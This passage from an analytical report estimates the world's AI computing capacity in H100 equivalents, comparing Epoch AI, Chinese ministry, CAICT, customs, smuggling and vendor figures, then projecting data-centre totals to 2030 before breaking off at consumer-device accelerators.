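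Two Epoch totals for the same chips also differ, partly because they treat delays and failures differently. The January 2026 sales table implies that Nvidia sold about 4.7 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2024, if each Blackwell counts as 2.5. The February 2025 study found the equivalent of 3.9 million. Matching the study's treatment means subtracting the last quarter's sales of 1.2 million H100e from the first total, adding about 0.3 million for chips sold before 2022, and then removing 7% for failures. The result is 3.5 million, about a tenth below the study's figure, which is close for two such different methods.

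### China's official total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total, but the US government does not. In August 2023 the ministry announced 197 exaFLOP/s (1.97 × 10^20 FLOP/s), second in the world after the United States. A reader of The Chip Letter cited this figure in a comment on the newsletter's 2023 article about world computing resources, as evidence that its world total might be too low. According to the news report the reader quoted, the ministry gave no figure for the United States.

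The two figures do not conflict, because the newsletter's tally was in FP64 and left out private data centres. The ministry's figure is in FP32 and covers all kinds of data centres, including AI and supercomputing centres, but not phones or personal computers.

Later announcements are harder to compare because the ministry changed its headline measure in 2025.

| Date | ExaFLOP/s | What the figure covers | Format |
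|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 197 | All computing centres | FP32 |
| End of 2023 | 230 | All computing centres | FP32 |
| End of 2024 | 280, including 90 for AI | All computing centres | FP32 |
| March 2025 | 748 | AI computing only | FP16 |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing only | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | Over 1,590 | AI computing only | FP16 |

Nearly all of the apparent jump in AI capacity from 90 to 748 exaFLOP/s in three months must come from the new number format. A ratio of about eight would make sense if the ministry had previously used the chips' real FP32 speeds, which are often many times lower than their FP16 speeds.

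Using the wrong number format with these figures causes large errors. Dividing China's 2023 total of 197 exaFLOP/s by the H100's FP16 speed gives 200,000 H100s, while dividing by its FP32 speed gives 2.9 million. Neither count describes the hardware China had, because most of the total came from ordinary processors.

The ministry's figure for the end of 2025, 1,590 exaFLOP/s, is easier to check. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, it equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's smuggling study implies that China had 1.9 to 2 million. A gap of this size is unsurprising, because the ministry counts chips in use and Epoch counts chips acquired.

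The growth in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. An extra 800 exaFLOP/s in six months would be about 800,000 H100e. For all of 2025, Epoch estimates 530,000 H100e from Huawei and 480,000 from smuggling. Operators may have been installing chips that arrived earlier, or the ministry may have started counting more sites.

### CAICT's world total

CAICT estimates a world total by adding up recent server shipments:

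capacity = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × average speed of that year's servers)

The estimate calculates the capacity of ordinary servers and AI servers separately, then adds supercomputers, mostly from published rankings. The total for the end of 2023 was 1,397 exaFLOP/s, made up of 497 for ordinary servers, 875 for AI servers and 25 for supercomputers. The estimate counts every server as working for six years, then drops it from the total.

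CAICT converts the AI part to FP32, and its method seems to give a much higher figure for the same chips than the ministry's does. If it halves FP16 speeds, the 875 exaFLOP/s for AI servers would be 1,750 in FP16. Epoch's figure for Nvidia's data-centre chips at that date is 1,420, and TPUs and other chips could account for most of the difference. If CAICT had used the chips' actual FP32 speeds, 875 exaFLOP/s would mean several times more AI chips than Nvidia had sold.

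A second series uses a narrower count. NAAI's *The computing power industry is thriving*, the documentation of a computing-network project, puts the world total at 910 exaFLOP/s in FP32 at the end of 2023, up 40% in a year. It doesn't name the original source, but the figure matches one that CAICT has published elsewhere. The growth rate implies a total of 650 exaFLOP/s for 2022, but CAICT's server-shipment series gives 906 for that year. Combining the 906 from one series with the 910 from the other would make it look as if the world's computing capacity barely grew in 2023.

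The choice of hardware also changes China's rank. CAICT credited China with 302 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2022, a third of CAICT's world total and almost level with the United States. The ministry's figure for that date was 180 exaFLOP/s. China has a large share of the world's ordinary servers, so it looks much stronger in totals that include them than in counts of AI chips.

### National shares from customs records

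The shares of AI computing power given earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022, come from an estimate that Epoch AI based on customs records and published in October 2026. The Chinese share includes the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If the 72% also runs to mid-2026, that half-year makes up about a third of the total, so the US share before 2026 was about 69%.

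The estimate relies on the fact that manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Most chips therefore leave one island and pass through customs at least once. Huawei's chips are the main exception, which is why Epoch adds data on domestic production. In outline, customs values become chip counts like this:

chips staying in a country = (imports − re-exports) × AI share of the value ÷ value per chip + chips made at home

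Suppose a country imports $12 billion of servers and re-exports $2 billion. If 80% of the remaining $10 billion is AI hardware worth $46,500 per chip, about 172,000 chips stay in the country. If they are all GB200s, they provide 430,000 H100e.

The AI share is hard to estimate because customs codes don't isolate AI hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $47.5 billion in roughly the same year, so its AI hardware can account for at most about a sixth of those imports. OEC's code for servers is too narrow. It covered only $35 billion of imports, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone, so many AI servers must have crossed borders under other codes. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that such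 groupings of codes are editorial choices and include ordinary processors, memory and computer assemblies.

Trade statistics also stop counting chips as chips once they are built into a product. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from a US think tank, reasons that the United States can be expected to import about 15% of the world's chip production. In 2023 the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports, when world chip exports were around $800 billion. A GPU that arrives inside a finished server counts as part of a computer. Estimates of AI hardware therefore have to include servers as well as chips, without counting a chip again when the server containing it crosses another border.

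A country's share of world imports is more reliable than its estimated chip count. If the assumed value per chip is 20% too high everywhere, every count is too low but the shares stay the same. The error doesn't cancel out this way when countries buy different chips. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

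Spending is an even worse guide to computing capacity. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which provided around 220,000 H100e, or 12,000 per billion dollars. In the largest US smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100e, or 56,000 per billion. An estimate that applied either ratio to both kinds of import would be wrong by more than a factor of four for one of them.

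Lists of known sites can also be used to divide the total by country. In the 2025 list by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. They consider the list broadly representative despite its low coverage, but Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. The customs estimate also ranks China second but gives it a smaller share than the list does, so any undercount of Chinese sites on the list is probably not the main reason the two differ.

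### Smuggled chips

US export controls give smugglers a reason to keep chips out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. One is based on chips leaving legal supply chains, and the other on chips for sale in China.

For the first route, the researchers collected court cases and news investigations covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for roughly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither figure shows how many chips reached China, so the researchers reduced both and then scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases.

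A rough version of the sum shows which assumption matters most. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing ones and all the rest gives 190,000 H100e. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, 152,000 remain. Epoch's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, which implies a total of about 610,000. At a detection rate of 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. Epoch's own result for this route is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection explains nearly all of the range. (The main text gives that rate as 10% to 80%, but a footnote has 10% to 60%.)

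The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval than the first method. Averaging the two methods gives the published median of 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world total.

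The two methods are not fully independent, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. Their agreement therefore only mildly supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands.

Other smuggling estimates give similar numbers, but not all use the same unit. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch estimates 466,000 physical chips, while an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e. Epoch's mix of chips amounts to 663,000 H100e, so its estimate is much higher than the analyst's.

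Smuggling hardly changes the world total, because Nvidia and its partners have already recorded the sales, but it changes China's share a lot. Epoch estimates that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, 6% of the world total. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises that share to 9%, and the ends of the 90% interval give 7% and 14%. The customs-based share of 10% is within this range, but it covers a longer period, so the agreement is only approximate.

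Customs records sometimes show traces of smuggling. The two countries in a trade should record roughly the same value. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it would represent 180,000 H100e, about a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. For example, an exporter may record the first port a shipment goes to, while the importer records the country it originally came from.

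### Chips in the wrong place for a national total

Some chips are hard to assign to a country even when their location is known. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. They are about 1.5% of the world's AI capacity, or around 15% of China's if China has 10% of the world total. AEI points out that UN trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs areas, so a chip moving between them counts as an export. None of the stored chips was running, and a national total could include all of them or none.

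Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Neither the customs shares nor the smuggling estimate includes these chips in China's total. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, the chips are Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. China's 10% share is based on location, so it could considerably understate the computing power available to Chinese companies.

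### Shares by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents data that divide the same stock by owner. Epoch AI found that the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The US share is almost the same, at 72%, but it covers a different set of chips, because the five companies have data centres in many countries and the United States also contains chips owned by SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and others.

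Nvidia does not publish a list of what each customer bought, but it has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue between the companies, then checks the result against their capital spending and adjusts it, for example by raising Meta's share. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to assign because nearly all of them stayed with the company that designed them. The 71% figure is therefore more certain than the split between the five companies. That may change as Google sells more TPUs to outside customers.

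The China row in the ownership data differs from the customs share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as chips probably sold to companies based in the People's Republic, such as H20s and Huawei's Ascends. It leaves out smuggled chips but would include chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre abroad, which a share by location would exclude. On this definition, China had about 6% of the total at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Epoch's 10% figure because the two use different definitions.

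Shares by owner can't be added to the earlier figures for each developer's use. Microsoft's share includes many chips that OpenAI rents, so adding the two companies' figures would count those chips twice.

### Totals from AMD and Huawei

AMD's figure is the largest recent one in the table. At the CES trade show in January 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that global computing capacity had grown from about 1 zettaFLOP/s in 2022 to more than 100 in 2025. In its press release, AMD repeats the 100 zettaFLOP/s figure and forecasts more than 10 yottaFLOP/s within five years, but doesn't give the number format or say which hardware it counted.

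The starting figure of 1 zettaFLOP/s fits a count of AI chips, because Nvidia data-centre chips total 0.85 zettaFLOP/s in FP16 at the end of 2022 in Epoch's series. It is too low for a count of all computers, since consumer graphics chips alone probably had several times that.

AMD's later figure is two and a half times Epoch's 8-bit total for the end of 2025, and chipmakers' headline speeds could explain the difference. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by then. At their advertised FP4 speed with sparsity, 20 petaFLOP/s each, those chips come to 68 zettaFLOP/s. Nvidia's other AI chips, about 5 million H100 equivalents, would add 20 zettaFLOP/s at their sparse 8-bit speed. The remaining 6.5 million H100 equivalents would add 13 zettaFLOP/s at their dense speed, bringing the total to 101. AMD has not published its calculation, so this explanation is a guess, but it reproduces AMD's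 total without assuming any additional chips.

If the guess is right, part of the growth Su described came from changing formats. Su's hundredfold increase in three years equals growth of 4.6 times a year. Epoch estimates that AI capacity, measured in a constant format, grows 3.3 times a year, or 36-fold in three years.

Huawei states its number formats more clearly, although its best-known figures are forecasts. Its 2021 report *Intelligent World 2030* predicted that by 2030 general computing would reach 3.3 zettaFLOP/s in FP32, ten times the 2020 level, and AI computing would reach 105 zettaFLOP/s in FP16, 500 times the 2020 level. These multiples imply 2020 levels of 0.33 zettaFLOP/s for general computing and 0.21 zettaFLOP/s for AI computing.

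Those starting values closely match CAICT's for the same year, 313 exaFLOP/s for ordinary servers and 107 for AI servers. The ordinary-server figures agree to within rounding, and the AI-server figures agree if CAICT halved FP16 speeds to get FP32, as its 2023 total also suggested. Huawei and CAICT may well have used the same data, so the match may not be independent confirmation. Epoch's series gives 0.14 zettaFLOP/s for Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2020, which is compatible with a world figure of 0.21.

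### Questions to ask of a published total

Most of these disagreements become clear once a reader has answered a few questions about each figure.

1. Which hardware does it include? News reports often drop this detail. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) also describes the figure as "global computing capacity", although it contains no phones or personal computers.
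2. Which number format does it use, and does it assume sparsity?
3. Is it a peak, a benchmark result or an estimate of actual use?
4. Are the chips sold, installed, running or only planned?
5. What date does the stock refer to? Publication can come months later, and AI capacity grows by about 8% to 10% a month.
6. Does a percentage have the same date and scope as the total it goes with? Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*, reports that more than 60 large sites, running or under construction, have about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. That implies a world total of 44 million H100e, when chipmakers had probably sold little more than 30 million. The 12 million may include unfinished buildings, or the percentage may be older than the count.
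7. Where did the number originate? Two articles with the same figure may both have copied it from one source, and a figure without a named source can't be checked for any of the other points.

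## Projecting the data-centre total

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing capacity: 2.3, 2.5 and 3.3 times a year. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the chips sold by the end of 2026 will total about 50 million H100e. Four more years of growth at these rates would give 1.4 billion, 1.9 billion or 5.9 billion H100e at the end of 2030. The rates differ because they cover different chips and periods, and only the lowest describes an installed stock.

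### What each rate describes

| Growth per year | Published | What grew | Period | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | February 2025 | Stock of Nvidia data-centre chips in FP16, minus failures | 2019–2024 | 2.2–2.5 |
| 3.3 times | January 2026 | Quarterly sales of AI chips, in H100e | 2022–2025 | 2.7–4.1 |
| 2.5 times | October 2026 | Quarterly sales of AI chips, in H100e | Since 2024 | Not given |

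The annual growth factor of 2.3 is an average over uneven years. In Epoch AI's quarterly series, the installed computing power of Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2023 and 2.8 in 2024. Part of the 2023 sales boom appears in 2024 because the study counts chips three months after sale, to allow for installation.

Epoch AI's headline gives 3.3 times a year as the growth rate of total available capacity, but the researchers fitted the trend to the chips sold in each quarter. The data also have two flaws that push the rate in opposite directions. One is that Nvidia's figures for the last quarter of 2025 stop in October, so sales appear to slump in that quarter. Fitting a trend to the published table gives 3.4 times a year with the partial quarter and 3.9 without it, so the published rate probably includes that quarter and is too low as a result.

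The other flaw is that the records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes sales appear to jump that year. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because it estimates that these companies accounted for under 10% of production in early 2024. In its table, however, they account for 25% of the H100e sold in that quarter, or 18% without Trainium2, which the table overcounts. Fitting only the Nvidia and Google data lowers the estimate from 3.9 to 3.5.

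### Why the stock and sales grow at different rates

The growth of the stock depends on how large the year's sales are compared with everything sold before:

growth of the stock = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. These growth rates and the stock of 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 give the stock and sales for 2024. The 2023 sales come from the January table.

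| Year | Sold (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth of sales | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.7 | | |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 2025 | 13.5 | 20.2 | 2.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 2026, projected | 29 | 50 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |

For 2025, the formula gives 1 + 13.5 ÷ 6.7, or 3.0. If sales had stayed flat in 2026, the stock would still have grown by a factor of 1.7. When sales growth slows, stock growth therefore slows later and less sharply. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock comes to grow at the same rate.

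The projected 2026 row starts from sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and assumes that sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year from there. Total sales in 2026 are only 2.2 times those in 2025 because growth was slow during 2025.

### Whether growth is still slowing

The October figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Quarterly sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, when Nvidia was starting to sell the H100 in volume. That growth began from a very small base: in the January table, quarterly sales rose from about 90,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 530,000 a year later.

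It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A lull is plausible because the GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200, so once Nvidia had largely switched to Blackwell, its sales in H100e could grow only if it sold more chips. Rubin should raise the speed per chip again, but Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by July.

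By contrast, Bogaart and colleagues note that Google helped sustain the 2.5-fold growth by doubling its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Those shipments rose by about 1 million H100e, and the 2.5-fold trend implies total sales of about 8 million H100e that quarter. Without the increase, sales would have been about an eighth lower. With only about ten quarters of data since the start of 2024, one such jump or one late product can hide a real change in the trend. Even if growth in 8-bit FLOP/s did slow, the capacity to run AI agents, which Li found growing much faster, might not slow equally.

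### Spending, performance per dollar and chip mix

Sales of computing power grow when buyers spend more or when each dollar buys more:

growth of sales = growth of spending × growth of computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. It measured performance in TPP, which counts the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8-bit speeds, growth is about 44% a year.

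The table combines Epoch's spending figures with the H100e sales above.

| Year | Spending on chips (2025 dollars) | H100e per $1 million | Growth of spending | Growth of H100e per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 33 | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 42 | 3.1 times | 1.25 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 69 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending. In 2025, spending and performance per dollar contributed about equally, so sales growth held up at 2.7 times even though spending growth halved.

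Most of the gain per dollar came from a change in the mix of chips. The H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023 and 1% two years later, when the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%. Epoch's method may overstate the effect of this change because it uses one price for the whole period for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it would miss a discount on an older Blackwell chip.

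Performance per dollar improves unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The next step, from the GB200 at $37,000 to the GB300 at $43,000, cut 8-bit speed per dollar by 14%.

A shift in spending towards custom chips could have a large effect on the total. Google's TPU v6e provides almost six times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, but it accounted for under 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Moving another tenth of that quarter's spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would have raised the total computing power bought by about 23%. The TPU's advantage would be smaller for an outside buyer, because Google pays its supplier's price, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin.

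### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published a compute forecast in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast has capacity growing by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. It depends on the scenario's more dramatic events only late in the period, when AI companies begin to automate some chip design.

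AI 2027 multiplies the total area of AI chips produced by their computing power per unit of area. It projects that the area will grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, limited by packaging and memory, and that computing power per unit of area will grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, in line with the historical trend. For 2025, the chips have the total area of 9 million H100s and 1.22 times the H100's computing power per unit of area, which gives 11 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

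| Year | Sold, forecast (million H100e) | Sold, later estimate | Stock at year-end, forecast | Stock, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13.5 | 18 | 20.2 |
| 2026 | 25 | About 29 | 40 | About 50 |
| 2027 | 60 | | 100 | |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 11% below Epoch's later count because two errors partly cancelled. The forecast started with too many chips and then underestimated how many chips companies would buy. It projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, but the actual factor was about 3.

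AI 2027 and Epoch also define an H100e differently. AI 2027 uses TPP, by which a GB300 counts as 3.8 H100e rather than Epoch's 2.5. About 1.5 million GB300s were sold in 2025, so Epoch's count would be about 22 million H100e in TPP. That makes the forecast 18% too low instead of 11%.

The stock probably passed 40 million, the forecast for the end of 2026, around September. It now has to double in only one year to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, and if sales keep growing at their recent rate, it would get there around October.

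The forecast did much worse on electricity. It projected 15 gigawatts for AI data centres in 2025, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for the chips sold by then. The difference came from the power assumed per H100e, not the number of chips. AI 2027 assumed about 750 watts, including cooling and other equipment, while Epoch's figures imply nearly 1,500.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

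Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on the AI Futures Project's work but projects slower growth. The AI Futures Project had projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. In its forecast, yearly growth slows from a factor of 3.4 in the past to 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031.

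These numbers are consistent if the growth factor falls by the same proportion each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, five yearly factors of 2.2, 1.91, 1.66, 1.44 and 1.25 lead to 376 gigawatts at the start of 2031. If the forecast refers to the end of that year, growth has to slow sooner. The starting factor of 2.2 also matches Epoch's sales data, in which the power rating of all the AI chips sold rose from about 5.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 12 a year later.

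A forecast in gigawatts understates the growth in FLOP/s, because newer chips perform more FLOP/s per watt. If the efficiency of the whole stock rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems, growth of 1.25 times in gigawatts would mean growth of 1.7 times in FLOP/s. The 370 gigawatts would then supply about 1.1 billion H100e at the start of 2031, more than 50 times the stock five years earlier. Computing capacity would therefore more than double each year on average, even under this forecast of a slowdown.

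National shares also depend on the unit. In a footnote, the forecast puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

The expected slowdown comes mainly from lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031 assumes, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, that about 700 machines will be in service by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts. If they spent half their time on AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast.

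This shows that 370 gigawatts is physically possible, but not why growth should stop there. The ceiling depends on the assumption that AI chips get half of all advanced logic wafers. They used only 11% to 12% in 2025, so reaching half would take a great deal of capacity from phones and personal computers. If AI companies outbid phone makers for even more, the ceiling would be higher.

### The limits on supply

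Manufacturers have quickly expanded packaging and memory, which Epoch AI identified as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. AI 2027 reports that each grew about 2.5 times in 2024. For later years, it assumed capacity would double annually, then lowered the growth to 1.65 times a year because newer chips are harder to package and their memory is harder to stack. In 2025, both grew about 1.9 times, with memory measured in dollars. These bottlenecks can limit a given year's output without stopping growth over several years.

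Wafers hardly constrain AI chips today, because AI chipmakers can take capacity from other products, but that capacity is finite. AI 2027 assumes that advanced wafer capacity grows about 15% a year. If AI's use of wafers grows 1.65-fold a year from 11.5% of the supply in 2025, it reaches a third of the supply in 2028 and 70% in 2030. Once AI chips use nearly all the wafers, their total area can grow only as fast as wafer production. With computing power per area still rising 1.35-fold a year, sales in FLOP/s would grow about 1.55-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. AI 2027 expects wafer supply to start slowing AI chip production after 2027.

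Electricity limits how many chips can run, not how many factories can make. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so the sites that will open in 2028 are mostly in planning or under construction now. A power shortage would first appear as a longer delay between when chips are sold and when they start running, which a count based on sales would miss.

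Local resistance is growing too. Uko (2026) reports that it blocked $68 billion worth of data-centre projects in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Developers can move a blocked project elsewhere, so not all of that capacity is lost. Vincent (2026) summarises industry research showing that construction was still accelerating in August despite community opposition and shortages of power and workers.

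Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. They can do so for years if investors expect the chips to pay for themselves. Investors have some reason to expect this, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

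Not everyone expects these limits to bind by 2030. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined the possible bottlenecks to scaling and concluded that each could probably be overcome. The study examined whether AI training could continue on trend. That is a weaker requirement than constant growth of the world total, because a single developer can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips.

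### A projection to 2030

The projection starts with 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 29 million sold that year. In the constant case, sales keep growing 2.5 times each year. In the declining case, the growth factor falls by 13% each year, from 2.5 to 1.25 in 2031. The 1.25 comes from Europe 2031, but applying it to sales in H100e makes this case more pessimistic than Europe 2031's forecast in gigawatts.

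| Year | Constant: sold (million H100e) | Constant: total | Declining: growth of sales | Declining: sold | Declining: total | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 | 50 | | 29 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 73 | 123 | 2.18 times | 64 | 113 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 183 | 306 | 1.89 times | 121 | 234 | 1.3 |
| 2029 | 458 | 764 | 1.65 times | 199 | 433 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 1,145 | 1,908 | 1.44 times | 286 | 720 | 2.7 |

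By the end of 2030, the constant case reaches 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 8-bit formats and the declining case reaches 1.4 × 10^24. Both totals include retired chips, and this matters more in the declining case.

The next table estimates what each case would require. It assumes that performance per watt grows 34% a year, 8-bit performance per dollar 44%, performance per chip area 35% and wafer capacity 15%.

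| Requirement in 2030 | Constant | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all chips sold | 660 gigawatts | 250 gigawatts |
| Spending on chips that year | $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Share of advanced wafers that year | 108% | 27% |

The constant case would need more advanced wafers than the world would produce. Faster factory construction or a larger increase in speed per chip could bring its share of those wafers below 100%, but hardly any would be left for phones and computers. It would also need nearly a fifth of the electricity the world now generates on average. Spending on chips would be about 14 times its 2025 level, not counting servers, networks and buildings.

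The declining case fits within all three limits but may be too low, because forecasts of AI computing capacity have tended to be too low. For example, Huawei predicted in 2021 that capacity would reach 105 zettaFLOP/s in FP16 by 2030. That equals about 106 million H100e, which both cases pass in 2027. Around 1 billion H100e, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2030, and it is close to Europe 2031's forecast after conversion from gigawatts.

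AMD's forecast of more than 10 yottaFLOP/s (10^25 FLOP/s) within five years is far higher, but AMD's figure for 2025 was already 2.5 times Epoch's. If the same difference in counting applies to the forecast, it is equivalent to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s by Epoch's count, which almost exactly matches the constant case.

At the end of 2027 the totals in the two cases differ by only 8%, less than the likely error in the count. Sales in 2028 would be the first clear sign of which case is closer, at 183 million H100e in one and 121 million in the other.

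## Projecting accelerators in consumer hardware

The 8-bit capacity of the world's phones and personal computers will probably slightly more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. The capacity of AI chips in data centres is on course to grow about 20-fold over the same period, so the consumer share of the combined total would fall from roughly 39% to 7%. The number of phones and computers in use has stopped growing, and data centres are buying much of the memory that new devices need.

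### How accelerators get into consumer devices

An NPU is a grid of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Its rating counts that as two operations:

TOPS = number of circuits × 2 × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

Intel's first laptop NPU, from 2023, had 4,096 multiply-accumulate circuits running at 1.4 GHz, which gives 11.5 TOPS. The 2024 version had 12,288 circuits at 1.95 GHz, or 48 TOPS. Most of the improvement came from tripling the number of circuits. Microsoft had just set 40 TOPS as the minimum for its Copilot+ PC label. Once Intel had passed that minimum, it had little reason to go further, and its 2026 NPU reaches 50 TOPS.

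The NPU is part of the main processor, so people who buy a new phone or laptop get one whether or not they want it. Nvidia added matrix units, called tensor cores, to its gaming graphics cards in 2018, and Apple added similar circuits to the iPhone's graphics unit in 2025. In cars, the accelerators are in a separate driving computer.

The table gives the makers' ratings in 8-bit TOPS. The figures for Nvidia's cards and car computers are dense speeds. For the two latest car computers, these are half the advertised sparse speeds.

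| Product line | Ratings by year |
|---|---|
| Apple phone NPU | 5 (2018), 11 (2020), 17 (2022), 35 (2023), 35 (2024) |
| Intel laptop NPU | 11.5 (2023), 48 (2024), 50 (2026) |
| AMD laptop NPU | 10 (2023), 50 (2024), 60 (2026) |
| Qualcomm laptop NPU | 45 (2024), 80 (2026) |
| Nvidia mid-range gaming card (RTX 2060 to 5060) | 103 (2019), 102 (2021), 121 (2023), 153 (2025) |
| Nvidia top gaming card (RTX 2080 Ti to 5090) | 215 (2018), 284 (2020), 661 (2022), 838 (2025) |
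| Nvidia car computer (Xavier, Orin, Thor) | 30 (2020), 127 (2022), 500 (2025) |

Apple's rating rose sevenfold from 2018 to 2024, or 3.5-fold (23% a year) if a factor of two in the 2023 jump came from quoting a shorter number format. The top gaming card gained 24% a year, but the mid-range card, which far more people own, gained only about 6%. Nvidia's advertised figures make growth look faster, rising from 242 "AI TOPS" for the RTX 4060 to 614 for the RTX 5060, but the first figure is for 8-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit, both with sparsity.

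### Sales of AI-capable devices

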